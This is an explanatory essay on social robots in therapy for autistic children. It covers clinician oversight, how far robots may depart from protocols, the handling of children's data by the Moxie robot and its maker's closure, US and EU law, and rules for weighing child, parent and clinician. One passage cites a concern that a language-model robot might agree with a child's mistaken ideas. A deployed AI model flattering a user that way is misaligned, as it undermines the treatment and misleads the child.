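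The software learns to interpret these measurements from examples that therapists have labelled. It estimates how likely the child is to be showing each behaviour the therapists care about, and can also report that it recognises none of them. It uses the recent history of the session to estimate how engaged and motivated the child is and how well the task is going.

Another program proposes the robot's next action, usually the next step in the clinicians' script, which sets out what the robot should do and how the child might respond. If the child seems to have lost interest, the program can leave the script and try to win back the child's attention. Therapists can also rule out behaviours that would upset a particular child. In the clinical trial, the robot had little room to improvise. Billing and colleagues describe twelve scripts, and a child moved to a harder level only after reaching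 maximum performance on the one before.

The therapist's screen shows the script, a set of alternative robot actions, and the software's estimates of the child's behaviour, engagement and performance. In the method Esteban and colleagues propose, the robot shows the therapist each action before performing it, and the therapist has a short time to choose a different one. If the therapist does nothing, the robot goes ahead. The software learns from the therapist's decisions, so the therapist should have less to correct over time.

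Letting the robot act unless the therapist objects saves work, but it treats silence as approval. A therapist who is picking up a dropped toy may miss the chance to object, and the software may then learn from its choice as if the therapist had approved it. The latest Kaspar avoids this by acting only after the operator approves, but the child has to wait for a click before every move.

Esteban and colleagues also designed an alarm. If the robot ran into a technical or ethical problem, it would switch to neutral behaviour and ask the therapist for help. Two years later, that part of the system only kept a log and the alarm was still only planned, so DREAM relied on a therapist to notice problems.

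The sensors could not have replaced that therapist. They detected happiness better than other emotions, and in realistic conditions they classified facial expressions correctly only about 64 per cent of the time. The trials took place in Romania, but in 2017 the speech recognition worked only in English, so a child who said in Romanian that he wanted to stop would have needed a person to understand him.

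The DREAM team also discussed whether a therapist should overrule the robot openly or use code words that the child wouldn't notice. Doing it openly seems better, since it shows the child that the robot can be wrong and that someone in the room can stop it.

### Remote control and unscripted speech

Teleoperation, or remote control, leaves the judgement to a person. Researchers in Michigan asked eight ABA practitioners to build their own sessions with the humanoid robot Pepper and run them with an autistic child. Pepper acted out an emotion and the child had to name it. The practitioners tried controlling Pepper with a virtual-reality headset, speaking and moving as the robot in real time. They also tried a commercial program, in which they prepared speech and gestures in advance and selected them on a screen.

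Operators could respond to the child at once with the headset, but they trusted it less than the prepared gestures because they couldn't see whether the robot was moving as they intended. They were often slow to find the right prepared gesture, though. Practitioners aim to praise or correct a child within five seconds, because a late "well done" may reward whatever the child has done since. Remote control provides human judgement, but the operator has to control the robot and watch the child at the same time.

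A robot with a language model doesn't need anyone to choose its words, but Li and colleagues still decided when the animal-like MiRo-E should step in and which of five strategies it should use each time, such as a breathing exercise or encouraging praise. The robot had trouble telling who was speaking and sometimes spoke at the same time as someone else. In an exercise meant to get a father to praise his autistic daughter, she answered first, and the robot continued as though it were talking to him.

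Li's team chose a small model because data-protection rules prevented them from sending the families' speech to a web service. Today's best models would probably handle the conversation better.

The researchers' instructions also caused a problem. To encourage physical touch, they had the robot act sad and invite the child to cheer it up. The autistic girl apologised to it: "Sorry, Miro, I know you're stressed, but we have to finish the game." A clinician who checked the instructions beforehand could have removed that appeal to the child's sympathy.

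*Pediatric social robotics in ASD* suggests that a language model might agree with an autistic child's mistaken idea of what other people mean, which the therapy is supposed to correct. Nobody has yet shown that this happens. The paper recommends filters and a clinician who can override the robot in real time. But the clinician may not hear a bad sentence until the child does. Someone could approve each sentence before the robot says it, but then the robot would need a full-time operator again.

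### What clinicians and families ask for

The ABA practitioners in Michigan wanted the robot to be consistent. They said that colleagues drift from the written procedure, so different people may teach a child the same skill in different ways. They also wanted the robot to adapt when a child lost interest or became upset. One pointed out that Pepper couldn't stop an exercise if a child had a tantrum.

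It is difficult to build a robot that teaches a skill the same way each time but also recognises when to stop. Not every practitioner's request should become a feature. One practitioner wanted to be able to move the robot into the path of a child trying to leave the work area. That might keep the child at the table, but it would also block one of the clearest ways a child who doesn't speak can refuse.

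They also wanted a library of ready-made exercises they could edit, automatic records of the child's progress, and controls that new staff could learn quickly. Most found Pepper easier to use than they had expected, but they had used it for only a few days and might be less enthusiastic after a busy month. Four therapists who had worked with DREAM for about six months also found it easy to use, but they wanted more accurate recognition and a simpler screen.

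A clinical team can shape a robot's behaviour more directly by helping to build it. *Interprofessional and Agile Development of Mobirobot* (Dyck, Galetzka and colleagues, 2026) describes a NAO robot that leads exercises for children recovering from surgery or fractures and for young psychiatric patients with depression or anxiety. The robot isn't a treatment for autism. Over three years, doctors, physiotherapists, a sports therapist, a psychologist, a psychotherapist and a nurse worked with four computer scientists, and the whole team met monthly.

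The physiotherapists considered it essential to be able to pause, stop and resume the NAO robot. The team also avoided having the robot judge how well a child was exercising, because it couldn't tell. It could say "Keep it up!" but not that a squat was perfect. When the robot couldn't perform a movement properly, it told the child to do the movement faster or more precisely than the robot had. Early on, its speech recognition was too unreliable to tell whether a child had understood an exercise, so a therapist entered the answer instead.

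Mobirobot's first exercise programme was fixed, but therapists and patients wanted to change it. The team added an editor that lets users choose the exercises, their order and the length of the breaks. They also let children chat with the robot through a language model, but only before and after training. This keeps improvised speech out of the exercises, although a child could still hear something unsuitable in the chat.

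Some of the psychiatric patients with social anxiety liked exercising alone with the robot. The therapists wanted to supervise them, but the children disliked being filmed, so the therapists watched through a window in the door. This shows what a clinical team can add, because an engineer might have just installed a better camera. A study of whether Mobirobot is practical and useful was still under way when Dyck and colleagues wrote, so there is no evidence yet that these choices improve treatment.

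In *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children*, Frenkel, Kirst and colleagues (2025) asked 40 autistic adults, 40 professionals and 43 caregivers about a robot that a therapist supervises. Participants watched a video of the robot, Pepper, teaching children to recognise emotions and to calm down when frustrated, and a version with an animated character on a tablet instead.

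| | Robot | Tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Average acceptance, out of 100 | 62 | 71 |
| Preferred this version | about 25% | 35% |
| Had at least one concern | 71% | 46% |
| Worried about the effort required | 32% | 4% |
| Doubted that it would work | 21% | 13% |
| Had ethical concerns | 15% | 8% |

A third of the participants supported both versions, and about 7 per cent rejected both. The best predictor by far of whether people would want to use the robot was how useful they thought it would be. Professionals were noticeably less willing to use the robot than the tablet, which seems reasonable if the tablet can teach the same exercise with much less trouble.

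All the participants saw a version in which a therapist stayed in control, so these results don't show that families would accept an unsupervised robot. They also saw the robot only on video, and may have missed some of its charm and its faults.

### How much should the robot be free to change?

A robot that keeps to the protocol gives the child the treatment the clinician intended. If researchers have tested that protocol, their results give some idea of what to expect, but they don't cover exercises the robot makes up itself. Responsibility is also clearer, because if the robot carries out a bad plan correctly, the person who wrote the plan has to answer for it. When the robot improvises, the clinician, the programmer and the company can all blame one another. Consistency also makes progress easier to measure, since a child may seem to improve only because the robot has made the task easier.

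These arguments depend on how good the protocol is. The DREAM trials had no untreated group. They also tested whole programmes, so they don't show whether a particular detail matters, such as giving a child three attempts at a task instead of two. A therapist who changes such a detail gives up little proven benefit.

The plan may also need to change with the setting. *Robots for Autism Therapy*, by Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati, reviews 304 studies published between 2001 and 2024. Early studies mostly used short, highly structured sessions in laboratories or clinics. More recent ones have moved towards robots that work more autonomously in everyday settings for days or weeks. A protocol that suits a quiet clinic may need longer breaks or fewer instructions in a kitchen with a baby crying.

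Children also differ in how they respond. In early DREAM experiments, in which people controlled the robot remotely, Esteban and colleagues found that it seemed at least as good as a human partner for turn-taking, especially for children with weaker skills, but less effective for imitation. Each child had eight sessions with the robot and eight with a person, in random order, so the researchers could compare the two for the same child. A clinician could use the same method to test whether a girl learns better from five-minute exercises or ten-minute ones.

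The robot could reasonably vary the theme, the order of exercises and the length of breaks, within limits the clinician has set. It shouldn't change the goal of the treatment or give more treatment than planned. It should record every change, because otherwise nobody will know which treatment the child had.

In ABA clinics, a behaviour analyst sets the goals and writes the plan, and a technician carries it out day to day. The technician can respond to the child but can't decide to teach something else. A robot is in much the same position, although it has far less judgement than a good technician.

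### When the child is distressed

Suppose the boy starts crying during the fourth exercise, and the protocol calls for six more. A good technician would stop, help him calm down and tell the analyst what happened. The technician doesn't need permission, because pausing an exercise doesn't change the goal of the treatment. The analyst can decide later, with the boy and his parents, whether to drop the exercise.

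A robot can easily stop, but it may mistake a child's distress for boredom. DREAM's software might then try to win back the child's attention when it should pause and call an adult.

Once a child shows signs of distress, the robot should also stop treating the therapist's silence as approval. It should wait for the therapist to tell it to continue, and the therapist should check with the child first.

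Some treatments upset a child on purpose. In the programme that Frenkel and colleagues studied, children play a video game in which they often lose, so that they can practise calming down. If the robot abandoned the game as soon as a child got upset, the child would lose that practice. The clinician therefore has to decide in advance how much frustration is acceptable, and explain this to the child and parents. In this programme a therapist stays in control and can have the robot suggest a break. The therapist's tablet displays readings of the child's heart rate, face and voice, but these are only clues to how the child feels, so the child should be able to stop even if the readings look normal.

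After the session stops, a person needs to take over. The robot can play quiet music or lead a breathing exercise, but a mother may know that her son needs ten minutes under a blanket with nobody talking to him.

### When a parent wants a different plan

Suppose the boy's mother sees some improvement and asks the robot for twenty exercises a day instead of ten. A technician would normally listen to her, explain that the analyst decides the amount of treatment, and pass on the request. The robot can do the same. If the clinician has allowed a range, such as five to twelve exercises, the robot can let her choose within it. Beyond that, it could offer the boy a game that isn't part of the treatment, if he wants one.

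Requests for less treatment are different. If a child wants to skip today's session, the robot should agree immediately and let the clinician know, because treatment depends on her permission, which she can withdraw. The clinician may think this is a mistake and try to persuade her, but shouldn't use the robot to continue treatment against her wishes. If skipping treatment would put a child in serious danger, a person has to deal with that.

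She might also want a different goal. She may care more about her son being able to order food in a café than about where he looks while he orders. The robot should send her request to the clinician rather than refuse it or improvise a café programme. The clinician should answer within an agreed time, perhaps a week. If she and the clinician can't agree, she can look for another clinician.

The clinician shouldn't always win such arguments, because the mother sees her son in cafés and the clinician may not. But if the robot changed the plan whenever the mother asked, the clinician would be responsible for a treatment that someone else had designed. The boy could also end up with more and more exercises as each adult added their own. The mother and the clinician should both ask him before they settle on a new goal.

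### When no clinician is watching

DREAM's supervised autonomy depends on a therapist who can step in within seconds. When the robot is used in a child's home, the clinician may not see what happened until the following week. A human technician visiting the home also works without the analyst in the room, but can notice that the child is ill, explain a problem over the phone and refuse to continue. The robot can do only a little of this.

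The review *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy* found that therapists led ten of the robot programmes it covered and shared control with the robot in nine more. Only two were either fully autonomous or described without details. In one system, a therapist programmed sessions that the robot ran at home without supervision. Unsupervised sessions may work well for practising a set movement, but a robot that practises social skills with an autistic child has to interpret far more of what the child does.

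At home, then, the robot should have more freedom to stop an exercise and less to continue it. The clinician should choose exercises that are safe to abandon halfway and set a firm limit on session length. The treatment Frenkel and colleagues describe deliberately frustrates children, so it would be a poor choice unless a prepared adult was there. The robot also shouldn't make an exercise harder just because its software judged the last few attempts successful.

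Before the first session, the family should know who will deal with problems. A nearby parent can help a crying child, while the clinician can decide whether to change the exercise. If nobody answers the robot's call for help, it should end the exercise, even if the protocol doesn't cover that situation.

If the boy stops early three days in a row, the robot should ask the clinician to review the plan before it offers the exercise again. A clinician who prescribes home sessions must have time to read such reports, because otherwise the robot is directing treatment for which the clinician is only nominally responsible.

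### When is the robot a medical device?

Whether a robot counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. In the United States and the European Union, a product intended to treat a medical condition is generally a medical device. A NAO robot that a school buys to teach programming isn't one, but a NAO with software sold as a treatment for autism could be.

*Pediatric social robotics in ASD*, published in September 2026, concludes that adaptive therapy robots for children generally come under medical-device rules in both the United States and the European Union. In the United States, it puts them in the Food and Drug Administration's category of "software as a medical device". Strictly, this means software that has its own medical purpose and isn't part of a medical device. An autism programme that runs on a general-purpose robot could fit that definition, but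 if a company sells the robot and its software together as a treatment, regulators may treat the whole product as the device. In the European Union, the robot would need a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation.

The maker then has to identify what could go wrong, reduce the risks and record how it did so. These risks should include foreseeable ones, such as a child becoming distressed while alone with the robot. The maker must also monitor the robot after selling it and report serious incidents. The paper stresses that makers can't rely on safety tests with adults, since children may react differently. It also recommends that whenever a clinician overrides the robot, the system keep a record that others can check, which would help establish afterwards whether anyone tried to stop the robot.

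These rules also affect how far a clinician can depart from the plan. Shortening an exercise will usually be within the robot's intended use, but adding a language model or using the robot with much younger children than it was designed for may not be. A clinician who goes beyond the intended use takes on more responsibility, and a company that makes such a change may need a new regulatory review. Medical-device status doesn't prove that a treatment works well, because regulators ask for less evidence for devices they consider low-risk.

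A company may be able to avoid these rules by selling its robot as a learning companion and not claiming that it treats autism. The boy could get the same ten eye-contact exercises whether or not the company makes that claim, so his mother should ask which clinician has approved them, who will read the robot's reports and whom she can call when her son refuses to continue.

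## Who should control the child's data and the robot's service?

The robot's reports to the boy's mother and clinician begin as recordings of him. The robot has to film his face to count eye contact and listen to him to answer. A human therapist also watches and listens, but usually keeps only notes. If a home robot depends on its maker's servers, the company also decides how long to store the recordings and whether to keep the robot running.

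Moxie is an unusually well-documented example. Its maker, Embodied, published detailed privacy policies before it closed in December 2024, while children were still using the robot. Another company has since revived Moxie. Only some of the children who used it were autistic.

### From the sensor to the parent's phone

At the launch, Embodied told Ackerman that 90 per cent of the processing took place on the robot and that camera images stayed there. According to Embodied's *Privacy policy* (2023), however, Moxie sent encrypted audio of each conversation to Google, which transcribed it and deleted the recording. The text went back to the robot so that it could reply, and then to Embodied's cloud storage. When a child asked something that Embodied's software couldn't handle, some of the text could also go to OpenAI, and Embodied filtered the answer before Moxie spoke it.

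Software on the robot measured the child's facial expressions from the video, deleted the video and sent the measurements to the cloud. It also made a face template, a set of measurements for telling one person from another.

| Data | Where Moxie sent it | How long Embodied could keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Nowhere | Until the robot had measured the child's expressions |
| Expression measurements | Cloud storage | 18 months |
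| Face template | Cloud storage | Life of the account, unless inactive for 36 months |
| Sound | Google | Until Google had transcribed it |
| Transcripts | Cloud storage, with some text to OpenAI | 18 months |
| Details of each interaction, such as hugs and replies | Cloud storage | 18 months, with exact times for the first three |
| Activities and progress scores | Cloud storage and the parent's app | 36 months |

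Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* credits Embodied for its care with images and sound recordings. It expresses less confidence about the transcripts, which would contain a child's secrets.

Embodied filed the transcripts under a random number and said it couldn't connect that number to a family unless a parent chose to share it with customer service. But a child can still reveal who he is by saying something like "I'm Leo and my mum works at the bakery in Elm Street." The text that went to OpenAI didn't include the number, though it could include the child's nickname.

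The parent's app held a recovery key that Embodied didn't have. This limited what the company's staff could look up, but a parent who lost the key or access to the app could no longer have all the family's data deleted, because Embodied couldn't tell which data was theirs. Embodied's policy also gave two contradictory accounts of staff access to the face template, and a parent can't give informed consent to both. In one, staff could read the template but not tell whose it was, and in the other they could tell whose it was but not read it.

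The data flow also changed over time. Under Embodied's *Children's Privacy Statement* (2021), Moxie sent encrypted pictures of the child's face to the cloud. By the end of 2023 it sent only the template, which was an improvement, but OpenAI had joined the companies that received some of the child's words. A parent who had read only the 2021 statement wouldn't have known about OpenAI's involvement.

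Moxie could also record anyone else in range. If a visiting cousin asked the robot to remember her, it stored her side of the conversation and a template of her face in the first child's account, even though her own parents might never have heard of Moxie.

### What the progress scores measured

Embodied told Ackerman that Moxie would measure progress using the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, an established measure of everyday skills, and use the results to choose the child's next activities. The Vineland normally relies on a parent or teacher to describe what the child does in daily life, but Moxie could observe only what the child did with it.

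In *Understanding Insights Through the Embodied Moxie Parent App*, Embodied's chief technology officer, Scherer, explained the scores to parents. According to Scherer, the app had cognitive, social and emotional sections, each based partly on the child's answers to Moxie's questions. The cognitive section also used reading time and the number of books. The emotional section also used time spent on breathing and similar exercises, and badges for empathy. The social section also used the time the child spent engaged with Moxie, the child's share of the talking and the average length of the child's sentences.

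So a child who spent the weekend with the robot and ignored a visiting cousin could have earned a better social score. In Meng's trial, the autistic children who kept their robot used it often but made no social progress. An app like Moxie's might still have shown some of their guardians an encouraging graph.

The measures also suit some children better than others. The engagement measure included whether the child sat where Moxie could see them, so a child who listens best while pacing behind the robot would score lower. Average sentence length would be zero for a child who communicates with picture cards.

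Scherer warned parents that the scores depended heavily on time spent with Moxie and gave an incomplete picture of a child's development. But parents could still easily misread the label "social". It would be more useful to tell them that the child talked with the robot for 20 minutes and answered six of eight questions about feelings. A clinician could then ask whether any of this happens with people. Embodied also advertised that 71 per cent of children improved their social skills with Moxie, without explaining on the same page who measured the improvement or what the children were compared with.

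### Who gains and who bears the risk

The child gains most from the processing that happens during a conversation. Moxie had to turn his speech into text to answer him. To continue the conversation the next day, it had to store a few facts, such as his dog's name, but not 18 months of transcripts.

Embodied used the transcripts partly to improve its AI. Better software may help the child whose words were transcribed, if he still has the robot by then, but the company and its future customers gain more. Embodied also used children's preferences to recommend activities, which it said was meant to increase their engagement time. Such recommendations may please an autistic boy with strong interests, but they also suited the company.

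A parent gains a record of practice they may have missed but loses some privacy, because the microphones also pick up private conversations, such as an argument in the kitchen. A clinician can see what happens between appointments but has to find time to review the data. Researchers gain evidence that may help other autistic children.

The child bears most of the risk, whoever benefits from the data, because the recorded words and face are his. His classmates could learn from a leak what frightens him, and he can't change his face as he could a password. Embodied also reserved the right to hand over data under subpoena, so a conversation about sleeping at his father's could turn up in a custody case.

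Control can also end up with someone other than the person who consented. Embodied (2024) offered clinics and schools a version called MoxiePro. A parent had to agree before the child could use it, but the clinician or teacher held the recovery key and received the reports. If Embodied changed its privacy policy, it would email whoever had bought the robot. A parent could therefore consent to the recording and then depend on the clinic to learn that the terms had changed. A clinic with such a robot should pass on those notices and give parents the same reports it receives.

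### When Embodied closed

In December 2024 Embodied told customers that an investor had withdrawn at the last minute and that it could not continue. In its *Closing FAQs*, the company said it expected its robot, Moxie, to stop working within days. It offered no refunds, but said it would try to give priority to people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days if its assets were sold. Families who had borrowed to buy one had to contact their lender. Moxie cost $799 by then, according to Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust*.

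The German news site heise online reported in *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* that it couldn't find the announcement on Embodied's home pages. The company had apparently sent the link directly to existing customers, and its online shop just showed Moxie as sold out.

Videos that spread online showed children upset by the news that Moxie's maker was closing. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) pointed out that the features that had made Moxie attractive, such as learning about its owner, would now make the loss worse. Sara Harrison also covered the closure in an August 2026 report on robot companions for MIT Technology Review. Longreads, which recommended her report, quoted one parent's post: "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed." Such posts can't show how many children were upset or for how long, since parents are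 less likely to film a child who isn't upset.

Embodied had told families that nobody could replicate its cloud services locally, but within weeks it sent customers a letter, *OpenMoxie Release*, offering free software that let a family run the robot from a home computer. Parents had to update the robot before the servers closed, by 30 January 2025 at the latest, and follow the installation steps exactly. Embodied had no staff left to help them and directed them to a Reddit forum. It also made no promise that the software was secure or met consumer-protection rules. A child could therefore lose the robot because a parent saw the letter too late or wasn't good with computers.

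A new company, Moxie Robots, later acquired the rights to the robot. It charges $39 a month, or less for longer subscriptions, to get an existing Moxie working again. Charging for its servers is reasonable because, as the company points out, it received none of the money families paid to Embodied. It estimates that about 5 per cent of the robots missed an old update and can't simply be reconnected. The company also lets parents jump the waiting list by telling friends and family about the relaunch, which is less reasonable because it gives the parent of a child who misses a robot a reason to advertise it.

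The revived Moxie has no memory of its earlier users. Embodied had promised to delete families' data when it dissolved, but had also said that the data would pass to any buyer. Moxie Robots says it received none. That is good for privacy, but to a child who told Moxie about his dog and his nightmares, the robot looks the same and seems to have forgotten him.

A family could have both privacy and continuity if the parent held the robot's memory. Embodied had already given each parent a recovery key for moving data to a replacement robot. It could have let families download an encrypted copy before the servers closed, delete the original, and decide later whether to give the copy to another company. The Moxie Robots app now has one button to export a family's data and another to delete everything. However, an export provides continuity only if another robot can read it.

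### What does the company owe the child?

One view is that a company owes the child nothing beyond what it owes the parent who paid. Toys break, favourite teachers leave, and a bankrupt company can't pay for servers. Embodied's terms allowed the company to end the service without notice, and it described the few days' warning it gave as a courtesy.

But Embodied had designed Moxie to be a trusted companion, so it could foresee that children would become attached. It also knew that the robot couldn't work without its servers. A company that creates both the attachment and the dependence should plan for the service's end while it still has money. It could give a third party the software for a home server before it sells the first robot, and set aside enough money to run the service for a few months. This would make each robot slightly more expensive, and a start-up may object that the extra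 cost could stop it from launching. But without these precautions, the family carries the whole risk, usually without knowing it.

Other social robots besides Moxie have lost their makers. The company behind Jibo, the robot in the early home study with autistic children, closed, and WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; ‘simulated love is never love’* used Jibo to discuss why people grieve for machines. Aldebaran, which made NAO and Pepper, collapsed in 2025. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* uses these failures to argue for industry standards on how a robot's service should end. A NAO that runs a clinic's own scripts can keep working after its maker closes, until it needs a repair, which is a good reason for clinics to prefer robots that work without the company.

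The child also needs an honest goodbye. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes an adult owner who told Moxie "I love you" near the end of its service. Moxie replied "I love you too", thanked her for her friendship and asked whether she had a special memory to share. It is kind to program a robot to ask for a memory, but not to have it declare love to a child a few days before it stops working, because that gives the child someone to feel guilty about. Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown, written in the name of the Global Robotics Lab from Moxie's backstory.

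An autistic child who takes words literally may wait months for the robot to wake up if adults tell him it has gone to sleep. It would be clearer to tell him that the company running the robot is closing, that the robot will stop talking on Friday, and that he didn't cause this. He can choose what to do on the last day and whether to keep the robot on his shelf. Most of the autistic children in Meng's trial coped without their robot, but they were going to get it back.

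A clinician who uses the robot for part of a child's treatment is responsible for replacing that part if the robot stops working. Practice in imitation or turn-taking shouldn't be difficult to replace, because autistic children in the DREAM trials learned about as much from a person as from a robot. Whatever the child did with the robot to calm down at bedtime may be harder to replace, so the family should practise an alternative while the robot still works.

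### US law at home, in the clinic and at school

The main privacy law for an American family that buys a robot like Moxie is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It protects children under 13, as defined in the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. A company must get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects a child's personal information. Under the eCFR's *Right of parent to review personal information provided by a child*, the parent can later find out what kinds of information the company has, refuse further collection and have the information deleted.

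COPPA gives rights over a child's data to the parent, so a nine-year-old can't use it to make a company delete what he told a robot, or to stop his mother from reading it. The parent's right to refuse is also limited in practice, because Embodied couldn't run its robot, Moxie, without processing sound and video. If a parent withdrew consent, Moxie stopped working for every child on the account.

The Federal Trade Commission published amendments to its COPPA rule in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). They took effect that June, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). *FTC Publishes Amendments to COPPA Rule*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, lists the main changes. The rule now covers biometric identifiers, which would include a face template. Companies need a written security programme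 and a parent's separate consent before they disclose a child's information for purposes that aren't integral to the service.

Sending a child's question to an outside language model so that the robot can answer is probably integral to the service, but giving the question to the model's maker to train its next product isn't, and would need separate consent. That requirement covers only disclosure to others, so it wouldn't by itself stop a robot company from using transcripts to improve its own software. The limit on storage may help more. Under the eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, a company may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for. The amended text, copied on EdLaw, also bans keeping the information indefinitely and requires a published policy with a timeframe for deletion. A company that wanted to keep a child's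 conversations for 18 months, for example, would have to explain why it needed them that long.

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covers most doctors, therapists and clinics that bill insurers electronically, along with "business associates", the companies that handle patient information for them. It doesn't cover a toy company merely because a child talks to the toy about being anxious. Embodied argued that HIPAA didn't apply to it even when clinicians used MoxiePro. It said the robot collected no health information and clinicians were solely responsible for following the law.

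That position looks weak for a robot used in therapy. Embodied's definition of health information included anything about a person's mental health or care, and a transcript of a therapy exercise seems to fit. Moxie Robots, the company that revived Moxie, takes a broader view, though under different laws. Its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Notice* (2025) lists transcripts, facial-expression measurements and progress scores as examples of the health data the company may collect. The notice covers people in Washington, Nevada, Connecticut and Maryland, and describes rights to see health data, withdraw consent and have the data deleted. These state laws partly fill the gap between HIPAA and ordinary consumer law, but families in other states may have no equivalent.

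If the boy's mother buys the robot herself and his clinician reads its reports, COPPA covers the maker's copy of the data. Once the clinician puts a report into the boy's medical file, HIPAA normally covers the clinic's copy. His mother could then have the maker delete its copy, but HIPAA gives her a right only to see and correct the clinic's record, not to erase it. If the clinic supplies the robot and has a contract with its maker, HIPAA may cover the data from the start.

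The federal law FERPA lets parents inspect their child's education records. The FTC's longstanding guidance lets a school consent to data collection on parents' behalf when the purpose is purely educational. Therapy in a school doesn't fit that description well, so the school should ask the parents for consent. Moxie had COPPA and FERPA privacy certificates, according to iKeepSafe's *Moxie Robot*, but these didn't guarantee that the robot would keep working.

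Some states have also begun to regulate artificial companions. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. When a company knows a user is a child, it must also tell the child that they are talking to an AI and regularly remind them to take a break. The law exempts simple voice assistants, but not necessarily a device that builds a relationship with its user, so it could cover a robot like Moxie. None of these duties obliges the company to keep the companion running.

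### European law and the reading of emotions

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rights over a child's personal data belong to the child, though a parent usually exercises them when the child is young. The child can ask to see the data and, with some exceptions, have it erased. The regulation emphasizes the right to erase data that a company collected online with consent when the person was a child. A boy whose mother agreed to the recordings when he was nine could therefore ask at seventeen to have them deleted.

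If a company relies on consent to offer an online service directly to a child, a parent must give that consent until the child reaches an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. Health data has extra protection, so using it generally requires explicit consent or another specific ground, such as treatment by a professional with a duty of confidentiality. An autism clinic may therefore have a legal basis for keeping session records that the robot's manufacturer lacks.

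Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned workplaces and educational institutions from using software that infers emotions from biometric data such as a face or a voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A school couldn't, for example, use a robot to detect boredom in pupils' faces. The ban doesn't cover homes, and a clinic treating autistic children may be able to rely on the medical exception.

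The European Commission interprets that exception narrowly in its guidelines and links therapeutic use to approved medical devices. This makes it riskier for a company to avoid medical-device rules by calling its robot a learning companion, because the company may be unable to claim a medical purpose if the robot reads emotions in a school. A school that relied on software like DREAM's would also often have acted on a wrong reading.

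### How much should the robot keep?

A robot that stores no data protects the child best against leaks, subpoenas and a change of owner. This worked for Pepper at the school, where staff were watching. At home, the robot wouldn't recognize the child from one day to the next, and the clinician couldn't use its records to find out why the child stopped on a particular day. Researchers would also lose evidence such as usage logs, which Meng's team lacked.

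If a child's data stays on the robot, the robot can use it in later sessions without sending it to the manufacturer, and the family keeps it if the company closes. But a parent may lose the data if the robot breaks and there is no encrypted backup, and anyone in the house who can unlock the robot may be able to read it. The robot must also run its software locally, as Li's did, which may make its conversation worse. Models that run on an ordinary computer are improving quickly, so conversation quality is becoming a weaker reason to send a child's speech to a server.

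A clinician supervising home sessions needs much less information than a robot can collect. For the boy in the invented case, it might be enough to have a daily count of his exercises (six on Monday, four on Tuesday and none on Wednesday) and a short clip of the moment he stopped on Tuesday. The clip could show whether he was bored, upset or distracted by his sister. The robot could delete it once the clinician has watched it, or after two weeks. A full recording would occasionally reveal something the summary missed, but few clinicians have time to watch an hour of video for each hour of practice.

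If only the clinician receives these data, the company can't use them to improve the robot. This disadvantages autistic children, because speech recognition trained mostly on non-autistic children's speech may fail to understand them. The company could instead pay families to record specific sessions for this purpose, with a visible start and finish. Families would then know which conversations the company had, although it would have fewer of them.

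Families should be asked separately whether their child's data can be shared for research, and those who say no should get exactly the same robot. The trials in this field are small, so researchers could learn a great deal by combining data from several clinics, often without needing the video. The published DREAM dataset on autistic children contains measurements of movement, head position and gaze, along with each child's age, gender and diagnostic scores. Researchers can use it to study how children respond to a robot without seeing their faces or hearing their voices.

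This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Someone who knows that a particular four-year-old took part might recognise him from his age and scores, and the way a person moves can be distinctive. Measurements also leave out important information. Gaze data, for example, doesn't show that a child said he wanted to stop, so sharing only measurements would repeat a weakness of the trials themselves. Trained clinic staff could go through the recordings, count the refusals and release the counts.

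A parent can legally agree to share a nine-year-old boy's data for research, but he should have a say too, and an explanation he can follow, such as "People who build robots want to watch this. Is that okay?" He should be able to say no to the video and still do the session. The clinic should ask him again when he is older, because a public dataset may last much longer than the robot or the company that made it. But by then, other researchers will have downloaded copies that the clinic can't retrieve. It is therefore safer to keep the recordings at the clinic and let researchers analyse them there.

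## How can the priorities be written as rules?

A therapist who hears the boy in the invented case complain about his exercises can pause to think about how to respond. For a robot at home, someone has to decide this beforehand, in a form that software can apply. They could rank the child, parent and clinician, add up their interests using weights, or give each of them authority over different subjects. They could also set a few firm limits and have the robot refer unclear cases to a human.

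### A fixed ranking

Under a fixed ranking, the robot obeys the highest-ranked principal who has expressed a wish. This rule is easy to program and explain.

If the boy's mother ranks first, the robot tells her that he hates the exercises, and it runs all ten if she wants. If the clinician ranks first, it runs all ten because the protocol requires them. If the boy ranks first, it stops the exercises and tells nobody.

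In the variant, where the boy says an adult at home hits him, ranking his mother first means she hears about it before anyone else, even if she is the one who hits him. Ranking the boy first keeps it from her, as he asked, but gives the robot no reason to tell anybody else. Ranking the clinician first works best here, but in the original case it makes the boy finish exercises he hates. No order of the three gives an acceptable result in both cases.

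A designer could rank values instead of people. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes a framework for robots that live with older people, which puts autonomy above safety, privacy and three other values. In focus groups, older people and their carers broadly agreed with that order, except when someone's safety was at risk. That exception is large and would be larger for a nine-year-old, who is still learning to judge risks.

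### A weighted sum

A weighted sum allows compromise. Someone scores each option from 0 to 1 on how well it serves each principal's interests. They multiply each score by that principal's weight and add up the results, and the robot picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose the robot can send the boy's mother a full transcript, a summary whose contents everyone agreed on beforehand, or nothing. The boy wants nothing sent, though he would accept the summary. His mother wants the transcript. The clinician prefers the summary, then the transcript, then nothing. The scores below are invented, and the weights are in the order child, parent, clinician.

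| Option | Child | Parent | Clinician | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.38 | **0.82** |
| Agreed summary | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | **0.69** | 0.66 |
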